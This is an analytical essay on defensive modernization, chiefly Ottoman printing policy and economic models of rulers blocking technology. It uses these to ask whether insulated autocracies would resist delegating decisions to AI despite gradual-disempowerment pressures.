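# Defensive modernization: autocracies that adopted restricted technologies after foreign defeat, and what this implies for AI

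## What defensive modernization is and why it is compared with AI

Defensive modernization is the adoption of foreign technology and institutions by rulers who want to resist stronger foreign states. The usual examples come from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when western European armies and navies pulled ahead. Governments in Istanbul, Beijing, Edo (now Tokyo) and St Petersburg then remodelled their armies, and later their schools, courts and tax offices, to avoid conquest or coercion. Each had earlier restricted, or at least neglected, some technology already in use abroad. Their change of course bears on the debate over whether an autocrat who faces no voters and no market rivals could keep making every decision himself while other states hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI).

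### Where the concept comes from

It is uncertain who first used the phrase "defensive modernization". It belongs to the modernization theory of American universities in the 1960s, which treated industrialization, secular government, mass schooling and social mobility as a single process, distinct from becoming Western. Cyril Black, a Princeton historian, was a leading exponent of the theory. His book *The dynamics of modernization* (Black, 1966) includes a 25-page bibliographical essay on what was already a large literature. Black's theory was a general one, however. In a 1976 essay, reprinted in *The International Environment* (White and Zurawski, 1980), he listed four assumptions that the school shared. One was that the growth of knowledge is the main source of modern change, but pressure from foreign armies was not among them.

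Comparisons of Japan and Turkey emphasize the foreign threat. Robert Ward and Dankwart Rustow edited the standard volume, *Political Modernization in Japan and Turkey*, in 1964. Esenbel (2006), in *Editor's introduction*, sums up their conclusion as "successful defensive modernization against the specter of colonization", under pragmatic leaders and with a strong military in a prominent role, though the wording may be hers. Historians writing in German use the same term, *defensive Modernisierung*, for the reforms German states made in response to the French Revolution and Napoleon, so the idea has been applied within Europe too. Curtin (2000), in *The World and the West*, has a chapter on "Varieties of Defensive Modernization" but covers Japan after 1868 in a separate chapter, under the label "Revolutionary Modernization".

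The word "successful" is contentious. Esenbel reports that critics of the 1960s school accused it of holding up Japan as an anti-communist model for American foreign policy. John Dower complained that it dwelt on stability and passed over ultra-nationalism, aggression in Asia, the misery of poor peasants and the suppression of labour. Success in this literature is therefore best read narrowly, to mean that the state kept its independence. That definition is enough for asking what rulers do under threat, but it leaves out who suffered.

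### How it differs from other routes to change

New techniques also spread through trade. Curtin describes small merchant settlements along trade routes, often dependent on the local ruler's permission, whose members worked as brokers between cultures. Goods and skills arrive this way because somebody profits from the exchange, and the ruler only has to tolerate it. Techniques can also spread through domestic demand, when a manufacturer buys a machine because customers will buy what it makes. Britain and the United States industrialized largely this way. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2002) adds a political condition, that the elites of both countries had little reason to block industrialization.

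Defensive modernization mainly serves the ruler. The army's needs come first, and he values changes that make his subjects richer chiefly for the tax revenue. In the world-history textbook *Traditions and Encounters*, Bentley compares the Ottoman, Russian, Chinese and Japanese governments and finds that all four reformed from the top down, at the rulers' discretion. All four economies lacked capital, free workers and infrastructure, which helps explain why so little changed until the state acted.

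Real cases mix these routes. Zafer Toprak, a contributor to the volume that Esenbel introduces, describes the late Ottoman economy as gradually integrating with Europe's, which happened alongside the sultans' reforms. The same railway could serve both trade and the army by carrying grain and troops. Attributing a change to a foreign threat therefore requires some sign of motive or timing, such as a ruler who refused the change before a defeat and agreed to it afterward.

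A list of famous modernizers also overstates how often defeat led to reform, because it leaves out the states that fell at once. A ruler can modernize defensively only if his state survives the first defeat. The Aztec and Inca empires did not. Smallpox alone often killed more than a quarter of an American population, as Curtin notes, and the survivors could not withstand the Spanish attack. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025), a study of why Japan reformed faster than China, restricts its theory to great powers and states large enough to become great powers, because a weaker state such as late Joseon Korea might reform and still be too weak to survive.

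### The four regimes

The Ottoman sultans ruled Anatolia, much of the Balkans and much of the Arab world from Istanbul. They depended on the janissaries, their standing infantry, and on the ulama, the religious scholars who staffed the courts and schools. The technology in this case is printing in Arabic script, which Ottoman Muslims hardly used before the 1720s. The shock was a military defeat, in a war that Russia won in 1774. It cannot explain the first licence for a Turkish press, which was granted 47 years earlier. Printing shows why a ruler might hold a technology back, but to see the effect of defeat one has to look at the Ottoman army.

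The Qing, a Manchu dynasty, had ruled China since 1644. The court depended on hereditary Manchu-led troops and on officials who had passed examinations in the Confucian classics. It kept resisting railways for years after it began to buy and build modern weapons. The two shocks relevant here are the entry of British and French troops into Beijing in 1860 and the defeat by Japan in 1895.

Japan's rulers were the Tokugawa shoguns, military governors who had held power in the emperor's name since 1603. They depended on the lords of some 260 domains and on the samurai, a hereditary warrior class. Haym and Motin stress that the central government had little direct control over territory and people before 1868. The shoguns supervised the making of firearms. Their shock came in 1853 from a threat rather than a defeat, when an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived and demanded that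 Japan open its ports.

The Russian tsar depended on landed nobles, who owned serfs and officered the army. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the tsar and the elite strongly opposed industrialization and even railways until defeat in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 changed their attitude. Russia fits the group least well, since it was already a European great power and had itself inflicted the defeat that shocked the Ottomans.

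"Restricted" means different things in different cases. Japan's shoguns banned the building of large seagoing ships until 1853. Their supervision of gunmakers was closer to licensing, as was the Ottoman sultan's 1727 permission for a Turkish press. Later historians doubt the often repeated story that Ottoman sultans punished printing with death. Russia before the Crimean War looks more like a case of neglect, because Tsar Nicholas I built a few railways while his ministers argued against more. The distinction matters because a ban or a tight licence may suggest that a ruler feared a technology, whereas neglect may show only that he lacked money or saw no use for it.

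### Timeline and the three delays

| Year | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Russia | Sweden routs the army of Peter the Great, who rebuilds it on western European lines |
| 1727 | Ottoman Empire | The sultan licenses a Turkish press |
| 1774 | Ottoman Empire | The empire makes peace after losing a six-year war with Russia |
| 1807 | Ottoman Empire | A janissary revolt topples Selim III, who had raised a European-style corps |
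| 1826 | Ottoman Empire | Mahmud II destroys the janissaries |
| 1839 | Ottoman Empire | A decree opens the reform period known as the Tanzimat |
| 1842 | China | Britain wins the First Opium War |
| 1853 | Japan | Perry's squadron arrives |
| 1856 | Russia | The Crimean War ends in defeat |
| 1860 | China | British and French troops enter Beijing at the end of the Second Opium War |
| 1861 | Russia | Alexander II frees the serfs |
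| 1868 | Japan | The Meiji Restoration replaces the shogunate with a centralizing government |
| 1895 | China | Japan wins the Sino-Japanese War |
| 1905 | Russia, Japan | Japan defeats Russia, where revolution breaks out |
| 1908 | Ottoman Empire | The Young Turk Revolution restores the constitution |
| 1911 | China | A revolution begins that ends the Qing dynasty within months |

How many years each state took to modernize depends on where one starts and stops counting. Curtin finds a significant minority of Ottomans alarmed about Europe by the 1790s, about half a century before opinion in Japan reached the same point. Black, in an essay reprinted by White and Zurawski, described American survey courses that brought in Turkey with the reforms of 1839 and Japan in 1868. Ward and Rustow, in Esenbel's summary, put Japan's political take-off between 1868 and 1890 and Turkey's between 1908 and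 1928, a lag of 40 years. These accounts use different markers (a minority's opinion, a reform decree, the making of a nation-state), and a single figure would hide that.

Dividing adoption into three intervals makes the comparison clearer. The *waiting time* runs from a technology's proven use abroad to the shock, the defeat or threat that shows a ruler how far behind his state has fallen. The *decision delay* runs from the shock to a decision to adopt the technology that nobody later reverses. The *building time* runs from that decision until the technology is used widely enough to matter in war or government.

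In an invented example, a foreign army proves the military telegraph's worth in a campaign in year 0, but the king of another country sees no need for it. In year 30 that army defeats his own, and in year 34 he orders a telegraph line to the frontier. The royal couriers riot, and he cancels the order in year 36. His successor renews it in year 42, this time permanently, and by year 57 wires connect every garrison. The waiting time, from the foreign campaign to the defeat, is 30 years. The decision delay, from the defeat to the order that lasted, is 12 years rather than 4, because the first order was cancelled. The building time, from the lasting order to the finished network, is 15 years.

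The waiting time and the decision delay both depend heavily on which event is counted as the shock. Suppose a historian decides that a lost border skirmish in year 20 should already have warned the king. The waiting time falls to 20 years and the decision delay rises to 22, although the kingdom's history is the same. For China, Haym and Motin expect adaptation only after 1860, when they think East Asian governments could no longer doubt that they belonged to the same international system as Europe. Counting from the First Opium War in 1842 instead adds 18 years to China's decision delay.

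### The question about AI

An *insulated regime* is a government under weak pressure from voters, market rivals and foreign armies. The regimes in the four histories were insulated, some for generations, but after a foreign power beat or threatened them, they adopted technologies they had restricted. This is a reason to doubt that ruling elites will keep personal authority over force and government however capable AI becomes. Some people expect them to, especially where no voter or competitor can punish them for it, because if competition pushes people to hand decisions to machines, an insulated regime can refuse.

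The elites would be holding out against *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the sudden takeover in most AI risk scenarios, because it can happen without any AI system seeking power. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because economies and states cannot run without human work. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens as a result. Competition drives this process among firms, since a company that insists on strict human oversight would probably lose ground to one that cedes substantial control to AI.

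An insulated autocracy faces little of that market pressure, but it still depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs human agents to staff its security apparatus, and that the threat of a coup or an uprising restrains it. Rulers once depended on janissaries and samurai in this way. This dependence complicates the historical comparison. Acemoglu and Robinson explain resistance to railways and factories by a *political replacement effect*, a ruler's reluctance to allow change that makes his own removal more likely. An AI system that obeys orders soldiers might refuse could make his removal less likely, at least at first, so he might want it even without a defeat.

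If a regime has no market rivals, the pressure to change has to come from foreign armies. Neorealist theorists of international relations explicitly compare states with firms, arguing that states copy each other's more effective practices because those that do not will fall behind. Haym and Motin accept the comparison but start with cases in which states failed to adapt quickly. China had the resources to reform but reacted slowly. Firms can also be slow, as General Motors and Ford were in the 1980s, when they needed many years to adapt to Japanese production methods. Competition may therefore force a change only after a long lag, and the length of that lag matters a great deal for AI.

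The comparison also requires a distinction between *adoption* and *delegation*. Adoption means bringing a technology into use, whoever makes the decisions. Delegation means handing decisions, not just tasks, to another person, body or AI system. A sultan adopts a technology when he buys rifles for his guard, but he delegates when he lets a general staff pick the commanders and plan the war. Similarly, a security ministry adopts AI when it uses a model to translate intercepted messages for its officers, but it delegates when it lets the model decide whom to arrest and no official reviews the list.

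Kulveit and colleagues treat adoption and delegation as one step when they write of pressure on firms to "adopt and delegate authority" to AI systems. They expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely, so a firm that wants the full benefit would have to let AI make the decisions. The same claim about an army or a secret police would need its own argument. Rifles and railways could not make decisions, and rulers who gave up decisions while modernizing gave them to human ministers, officers and parliaments. An argument from these cases to AI therefore has to show both that a foreign threat would force an insulated autocrat to adopt AI and that using AI well enough to meet the threat would force him to delegate decisions to it. The four histories are direct evidence on the first claim but only indirect evidence on the second.

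## Why a ruler restricts a useful technology: Ottoman printing

Johannes Gutenberg introduced printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. No Ottoman sultan licensed a press for Turkish, then written in Arabic characters, until 1727. Historians have often attributed the delay to religious conservatism. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) objects that conservative rulers should have resisted other inventions too, yet the same dynasty adopted gunpowder weapons early and eagerly.

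The Ottomans first encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades some of the janissaries were using them. By the middle of the fifteenth century Ottoman armies outgunned their European and Asian enemies, and a century later most janissaries carried guns. Ogier de Busbecq, a Habsburg ambassador in Istanbul, wrote in 1560 that no nation was readier to use foreign inventions such as cannon, but that the Turks would not print because they thought their scriptures would stop being scriptures if printed. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, reproduces the passage alongside translations of the surviving decrees. Busbecq attributes the refusal to religion, whereas Coşgel and his co-authors attribute it to the sultan's concern for tax revenue.

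### A model of the ruler's choice

The ruler in the model wants as much revenue as he can get. He sets a nominal tax rate t but loses a fraction δ of the revenue to evasion, corruption and the cost of enforcement. His effective tax rate, β₀, is the share of his subjects' output that he keeps, (1 − δ)t. If the nominal rate is 20 percent and he loses a quarter of the revenue, β₀ is 15 percent. A *legitimizing agent*, such as the clergy or the army, raises β₀ by making subjects readier to pay, out of loyalty or fear.

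Now a new technology appears. Let θ measure how freely the ruler lets people use it. At θ = 1 nobody uses it and output stays at its old level, S₀. Output then rises in proportion to θ, up to the most productive use, θ*. Using the technology also changes the effective tax rate, which becomes β₀e^(γθ), where e is the constant 2.718 and γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy. A positive γ means that wider use makes people readier to pay, and a negative γ means the opposite. The ruler's revenue is output multiplied by the effective tax rate:

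R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

The derivative of the ruler's revenue with respect to θ is β₀S₀e^(γθ)(1 + γθ). Everything before the last bracket is positive, so revenue rises with θ when 1 + γθ is positive and falls when it is negative. If γ is negative, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. The ruler's best policy depends on whether that peak lies in the range from 1 to θ*.

- If γ is above −1/θ*, revenue is still rising at θ*, and the ruler allows free use. He does so even if the technology costs him a little legitimacy, because the extra output more than makes up for it.
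- If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks partway. The ruler permits uses up to θ = −1/γ and forbids the rest.
- If γ is below −1, revenue falls from the first use onward. The ruler bans the technology, although his subjects would have produced more with it.

Suppose θ* = 2, so free use would double output, and γ = −0.8. Since γ lies between −1 and −0.5, the ruler does best by partly restricting the technology, to θ = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

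| Policy | Output (multiples of S₀) | Effective tax rate (multiples of β₀) | Revenue (multiples of β₀S₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Partial restriction | 1.25 | 0.368 | 0.460 |
| Free use | 2 | 0.202 | 0.404 |

Free use doubles output but cuts the ruler's share by more than half, so he earns less than under a ban. The partial restriction earns him only about 2 percent more than a ban, and the cost of policing it could easily cancel that gain. Coşgel and colleagues allow for this by subtracting an enforcement cost, C(θ). They point out that a typeface is cheaper to police than a list of titles. An inspector can recognize Arabic type at a glance, but he has to read a book to know whether it is subversive.

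Oddly, the formula still multiplies the tax rate by e^γ at θ = 1, as if a technology that nobody used had already damaged the ruler's standing. Writing the exponent as γ(θ − 1) fixes this without changing the ruler's choice, because it multiplies all three revenues by the same constant. A more serious problem is that nobody has measured γ. The model can show that a ban might have left the sultans with more revenue, but establishing that this was their motive requires historical evidence.

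### Clergy, soldiers and notables

The sultans paid the religious scholars, known as the ulama, and appointed the chief jurisconsult who headed them. In return, preachers named the sultan in the Friday sermon and told believers that he had a right to rule. Jurists could also increase his revenue through their rulings. The tithe was in principle a tenth of the harvest, but the sixteenth-century chief jurisconsult Ebussuud ruled that the sultan could take up to half if the land could support it.

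In Coşgel and colleagues' account, this influence rested on the scholars' control of teaching. A student read a text aloud to his master and gained the authority to pass it on only after showing that he understood it. Cheap printed books would have let people learn without a master. This would have weakened the scholars' influence and made taxes harder for the sultan to collect, so γ was strongly negative for printing.

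For guns it was positive. Provincial cavalrymen collected taxes from the peasants as their pay, and most collectors of the poll tax on non-Muslims were soldiers. Firearms made these men more frightening and helped the sultan conquer more people to tax. The danger was that rebels might get guns too. *Guns and Books* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2009), which presents an earlier version of the model, includes this danger. In that version, the ruler has to pay his agents enough to keep them from inciting a revolt, and a technology that helps rebels raises the amount. The sultans forbade civilians to own firearms, with limited success. By the end of the sixteenth century, irregular troops whom the government had armed for a campaign and then dismissed were joining bandits and uprisings in Anatolia. Coşgel and colleagues judge that guns added only a small risk of revolt. Those uprisings make that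 debatable, but the sultans did go on arming their troops.

The third group, the provincial notables, explains why policy changed. They were members of leading local families whose standing came from land, wealth or ancestry. From the 1680s, a single notable appears in the records for each district, elected by his peers to represent it to the government. The sultans increasingly made such men tax farmers, who bought the right to collect a district's taxes, and later granted some of them that right for life. A notable's influence did not depend on controlling what people read, so the press did not threaten it.

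Meanwhile, the clergy's influence was declining. Twelve of the 42 chief jurisconsults of the seventeenth century came from five families, and corruption damaged the whole profession's reputation. Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes an extreme case from 1703, when rebels in Istanbul overthrew Sultan Mustafa II and a mob killed his chief jurisconsult, Feyzullah. As the sultans came to rely more on notables and less on scholars, printing threatened less of their revenue and γ moved closer to zero.

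Coşgel and colleagues explain Europe's quicker adoption in the same way. The Church had lost much of its power to legitimize kings by the end of the thirteenth century, and universities had ended the monasteries' control of book production. European rulers censored and licensed printers, but the longest outright delay the economists mention was 20 years, won by the scribes' guild of Paris. The economists also suggest that the sultans saw what Protestant pamphlets did to the Church and feared something similar. That fear could explain why a restriction lasted but not why it began, because the bans traditionally attributed to the sultans date from the 1480s and 1515, before Luther's protest of 1517.

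### Müteferrika's press

İbrahim Müteferrika, the first Ottoman Muslim to run a press, was a Hungarian from Kolozsvár (now Cluj, Romania) who had converted to Islam and served the sultan as a diplomat. *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)* (Sabev 2019) reconstructs his business partly from his estate inventory. Müteferrika printed a map of the Sea of Marmara in 1719. In a petition to the grand vizier, probably from 1726, he wrote that he had been trying to print for eight years, using the workshop of a Jewish printer named Jona. His partner, Said Efendi, who had been to France with the Ottoman embassy of 1720–21, contributed money.

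Müteferrika sent sample pages of an Arabic-Turkish dictionary with the petition and asked for permission to print 500 copies. The grand vizier approved. The chief jurist ruled that religious law allowed printing, as a useful way to produce many copies of accurate texts, provided that educated men read the proofs. Sultan Ahmed III signed the decree in July 1727 and appointed four senior clerics as proofreaders.

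The permission excluded Islamic law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. This exclusion left the copyists most of their trade and corresponds to a partial restriction in the model. However, Müteferrika may have proposed the limits himself, because in the translation that Pearse prints, the sultan describes the petition as already leaving those subjects out. If Müteferrika expected a refusal, he might well have asked for less than he wanted.

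The dictionary came out in 1729. By 1742 Müteferrika had published sixteen editions, mostly of history and geography. Sabev estimates that he printed between 10,000 and 11,000 copies, of which 2,981 were left when he died in 1747. On Sabev's most cautious count of 9,700 copies printed, he had disposed of about 69 percent, mostly by sale, though he had to halve some prices. All but one copy of the 1729 dictionary had sold, but about four-fifths of the copies of his last book, a Persian dictionary, were still in stock. Sabev considers this a respectable result for a first press and notes that Gutenberg lost his printing house to a creditor.

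The business did not last long after its founder died. Two former judges took it over, reprinted the first dictionary in the 1750s and gave up. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* attributes this to poor sales. In the early 1780s the French embassy tried to buy the idle equipment, but Raşid Efendi, a government scribe, bought it instead and printed two chronicles and a grammar at a loss. Coşgel and colleagues count only 33 books printed in the whole eighteenth century. Printing grew quickly only after the government lifted the ban on Islamic subjects in 1802 and founded an official newspaper in 1831. Six new presses opened in the following decade and published 278 books. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

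### Whether the sultans banned printing

Many histories repeat a story that Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic characters in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. Nobody has produced either decree. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the story as a rumour that began in early modern Europe, spread to Ottoman writers in the nineteenth century and came to be accepted as fact in the twentieth.

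In a tribute to Schwartz, the historian Ann Blair (2023) summarizes her search for the four bans that earlier writers mention. Schwartz found decrees for only two of them, and neither decree banned anything. One was Ahmed III's permission of 1727. Murad III issued the other in 1588 to protect the Bandini brothers, two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian (Leber 2025, *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*). The earliest source for a ban is a French book of 1584 by the friar and cosmographer André Thevet, who gave no evidence and had a poor reputation for accuracy. Count Luigi Marsigli, an Italian who knew Turkish and had been a prisoner among the janissaries, flatly denied that a ban existed. He wrote that the Turks did not print because they wanted to protect the livelihoods of their copyists, who he said numbered 90,000 in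 Istanbul.

Coşgel and colleagues stated the ban as a fact in 2009. In the revised paper they concede that the decree imposing it is doubtful but maintain that "some type of severe restriction" was in force. They cite a 1727 decree in which the sultan wrote that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". The sultans also let Jews print from 1493 and Armenians from the 1560s, but not in Arabic characters. Pearse concludes from much of the same evidence that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

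The decree's mention of a bride is weak evidence of an earlier ban. In the rest of the decree, the sultan laments the books lost in the Mongol invasions and the carelessness of copyists, but he never mentions an earlier prohibition. The lack of Muslim presses doesn't prove much either, since there would also have been none if no Muslim had wanted one. A remark by Nicolas de Nicolay, a sixteenth-century French traveller, is stronger evidence. He reported that Jewish refugees in the empire printed in Greek, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Hebrew but had no permission to print Turkish or Arabic. John-Paul Ghobrial, a historian of the Ottoman world, interprets this as a rule about non-Muslims, and he may well be right.

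Müteferrika's career is also evidence against the harsher version. He printed maps and experimented for years before he had a licence, and nobody punished him. A general ban on printing, punishable by death, therefore looks like a legend, although some restriction on Arabic type, at least for non-Muslims, is plausible. The economists' model is compatible with such a restriction, but there is much less to explain than if a sultan had threatened printers with execution.

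### Manuscripts and low demand

Shafir argues that the Ottomans knew about print but chose manuscripts. In the seventeenth century, handwritten pamphlets of two to twenty leaves circulated widely and cheaply. Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi, a scholar in Damascus, wrote at least 280 works, most of them pamphlets, and had readers from the Balkans to the Palestinian countryside. Pamphleteers argued over whether Muslims were allowed to smoke tobacco or pray at the graves of saints. Learned men complained when merchants, artisans and villagers joined these debates.

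If handwritten pamphlets already let half-educated people dispute points of religious law, the clergy had lost part of their monopoly before any Turkish press opened, and printing had less of it to destroy. A defender of the model could answer that a press would have multiplied the pamphlets, and that the learned elite did try to censor authors. But according to research that Sabev cites, the first printed books cost far more than manuscripts, so print would have taken a long time to undermine anyone's authority.

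The clergy also seem to have been comfortable with the press once it existed. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that religious scholars corrected the proofs, ran the press after Müteferrika's death and later directed its successor. Sabev also finds them among the buyers of Müteferrika's books. This is good evidence against the old view that a bigoted clergy fought the press, but weaker evidence against the economists, who hold that the sultan depended less on the clergy by 1727. We don't know how the scholars of 1500 would have reacted to a press.

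The simplest rival explanation is that few people would have bought the books. Historians generally put Ottoman literacy at 2 to 3 percent as late as 1800, against 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century western Europe, though printing had probably raised the European figure. Sabev examined Istanbul estate inventories from 1724 to 1748 and found 335 members of the tax-exempt ruling class who had left more than three books. Only sixteen of the inventories listed anything from Müteferrika's press. Many estates are missing from the records, so there were more readers than this, but the market was still small.

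Demand may also explain why Jewish, Armenian and Greek printers did better. They could sell abroad to readers of their own languages, as İstanbul Tarihi points out, whereas Turkish books had hardly any market outside the empire.

In the model, low demand means that θ* is barely above 1, because even the freest use of the press would add little to output. If θ* is 1.1 and γ stays at −0.8, the threshold for free use, −1/θ*, is about −0.91, so the ruler has no reason to restrict printing. Few people would print anyway, so a historian would find almost no Turkish presses, just as under a ban.

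Coşgel and colleagues reply that demand for the Qur'an alone would have supported some presses, and that low demand cannot explain why a government would restrict printing. They blame the slow start after 1727 on the sultan's monopoly and the exclusion of religious books. Sabev's sample gives this some support, since the book owners in it mostly had religious works, which Müteferrika could not print. But after the exclusion ended, only 60 of the 278 books published by the new presses of the 1830s were religious. Low demand better explains the decades after 1727, when a licensed press existed and still failed. For the centuries before, the evidence does not separate the effects of low demand from those of restriction.

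### Whether defeat played a part

The timing suggests that military defeat may have led the Ottomans to allow printing. The empire formally gave up most of Hungary in 1699, its first significant loss of territory, and ceded Belgrade to the Habsburgs in the peace of Passarowitz in 1718. Müteferrika submitted his petition eight years later, in 1726. The embassy to France set out two years after the peace, and Sabev credits it with much of the Ottoman elite's new interest in the West. Defeat may therefore have helped indirectly, by making some Ottomans more curious about Europe.

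The documents contain little evidence that military defeat led the sultan to license Müteferrika's press. Müteferrika offered to print dictionaries and books on astronomy, medicine, arithmetic, geometry and geography, and the sultan justified his permission by citing the scarcity of good copies. He blamed that scarcity on wars, but he named the Mongol invasions and the loss of Muslim Spain, not the empire's own recent defeats. In 1732 Müteferrika published his own treatise on government, which historians usually read as an appeal to learn from the way European states organized their armies. He had already held his licence for five years by then, so the treatise shows what worried him but is weak evidence of why the sultan had licensed him.

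Printing is therefore a weak example of adoption forced by defeat. The economists attribute the change of policy to the rise of the notables, and foreign armies have no role in that part of their argument. The government also left the press idle for most of the period from 1747 to the 1780s, so it probably did not think the empire needed printing to survive.

The press's revival after the defeat of 1774 was much more closely connected with war. When Raşid Efendi's chronicles failed to sell, he and his partner agreed to print three more books only if the state paid. All three were military manuals translated from the works of Vauban, the French master of siege warfare. The state then bought the equipment and in 1797 set up a press at its new military engineering school. Başaran writes that it did so mainly because the school urgently needed textbooks. Although the rebels who overthrew Ahmed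 III in 1730 had left Müteferrika's press alone, opponents of the army reforms plundered and destroyed its successor in November 1808, along with the new barracks.

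## How a foreign threat changes the ruler's choice

The printing model contains no foreign armies, so a ruler who would lose revenue by allowing a technology restricts it however far his neighbours pull ahead. Acemoglu and Robinson published a different model in 2002, revised in 2006, in which the ruler fears losing his throne to his own subjects and, once foreign threats are added, to an invader as well. The model gives an exact condition for when a foreign threat should change his decision, and that exactness makes its weak points easier to find.

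### The choice without a threat

The ruler taxes his subjects' output and wants to keep doing so. He decides whether to adopt a new technology that would multiply that output by α, where α > 1. His subjects then learn how costly it would be to replace him, and either keep him or bring in a new ruler, who can then adopt the technology. Whoever is in power at the end collects the tax.

The cost of replacing the ruler, as a fraction of output, is random and equally likely to fall anywhere within ½ of its average. It can be negative if he is so incompetent that his subjects gain by removing him. The average cost is μ when he has adopted the technology, so μ measures his advantage as the incumbent. When he has refused, the average cost is γμ, where γ is at least 1 and measures how much of his advantage adoption would destroy. This γ is different from the one in the printing model, which stood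 for a technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy.

If the ruler has adopted, a newcomer has nothing better to offer, so his subjects remove him only when the cost is negative. He survives with probability ½ + μ. If he has refused, a newcomer would adopt and raise output by α − 1, so they remove him whenever the cost is below that gain. He then survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). These expressions can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which no probability can do. The function P corrects this by replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The ruler adopts if

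α·P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

The left side is the ruler's chance of staying in power if he adopts the technology, multiplied by α because he would have more output to tax. The right side is his chance of staying in power if he blocks it. The ruler does better by blocking when the added risk of losing power outweighs the extra revenue, which is the political replacement effect.

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from Acemoglu and Robinson. The technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1), and adopting it halves the ruler's advantage (γ = 2).

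| Incumbent's advantage, μ | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he refuses | α × survival if he adopts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Adopts |

A ruler who faces strong competition (μ = 0) has no advantage to protect, and his subjects would punish him for refusing the change. A very secure ruler (μ = 0.5) cannot lose his throne either way, so he takes the extra revenue. With these numbers, rulers with μ between about 0.17 and 0.41 block the change because they are secure enough to survive refusing it but not to survive allowing it.

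In their 2006 article, Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why adoption might weaken a ruler. First, new industries may enrich his rivals, who can then spend more on challenging him. Second, he may lose track of where the danger lies. If he has twelve regiments and knows which three of his twelve provinces are restless, he can post four regiments to each of those three. If factories shift the unrest to provinces he cannot identify, he has to spread his troops evenly, one regiment to a province, and a revolt is more likely to succeed. Third, a ruler who has lasted for years is probably good at handling the conditions he has faced, and he may be worse at handling new ones. Because γ is never below 1, the model leaves out technologies that make a ruler harder to remove, as AI might.

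An extended version of the model adds income that does not grow with technology, such as a landowner's income from serf labour. A ruler with a lot of this fixed income has more to lose if he is overthrown and less to gain from the new technology, so he blocks it for longer. His resistance can still end without a foreign threat. Subjects occasionally replace a ruler, each new ruler adopts the technology on taking power, and output rises slowly until the fixed income matters little. Resistance ends this way only if the fixed income was the reason for blocking. In that case, a foreign threat brings forward a change that would have happened anyway, though perhaps very slowly.

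Acemoglu and Robinson place the nineteenth-century United States at low μ, Russia and Austria-Hungary in the middle, and Britain and, after 1850, Germany at high μ, because the landed aristocracy in those last two countries had secured its political position. But nobody has measured μ separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The historian Karl Wittfogel blamed stagnation in the Ottoman Empire and China on elites that were too entrenched, yet in this model the most entrenched elites adopt new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were weaker than they looked. Subjects and soldiers deposed many sultans, while the Qing were foreign conquerors who feared disorder and whose government probably spent only 1 to 2 percent of national income. This is plausible, but the model would explain very little if historians judged how secure a ruler was by whether he had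 blocked anything.

### Adding an invader

Now the ruler learns that a foreign state may invade in the next period. An invasion would remove him for good. The foreign state's technology is δ times as productive as his own was before he decided, and φ measures how serious the threat is in other respects. Luck also plays a part. The ruler escapes invasion with probability P[1/φδ] if he refuses the technology and P[α/φδ] if he adopts it, because a more productive country fights better. He has to survive both his subjects and the invader, so he adopts if

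α·P[½ + μ]·P[α/φδ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]·P[1/φδ]

Take the ruler in the third row of the table, with α = 1.1, μ = 0.2 and γ = 2. Without a threat he blocks, because 0.77 is less than 0.80. Suppose a threat appears with φδ = 1.25. He escapes invasion with probability 0.80 if he blocks and 0.88 if he adopts. The left side becomes 0.77 × 0.88 = 0.678 and the right side 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so he adopts. His subjects are as dangerous to him as before, but he accepts that risk because adoption now also lowers the risk of invasion.

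A threat cannot change every ruler's decision, however. If adoption would cut this ruler's advantage to a third rather than a half (γ = 3), he is certain to keep power against his subjects if he refuses. Without a threat, he compares 0.77 for adopting with 1 for refusing. A threat multiplies the figure for adopting by the ratio of the two chances of escape. This ratio is never larger than α, so the figure rises to at most 0.847 and he blocks under any threat. With α = 1.1 and μ = 0.2, a foreign threat changes the decision only if γ lies between 1.85 and about 2.24. Acemoglu and Robinson do not work out this limit, but it follows from their condition.

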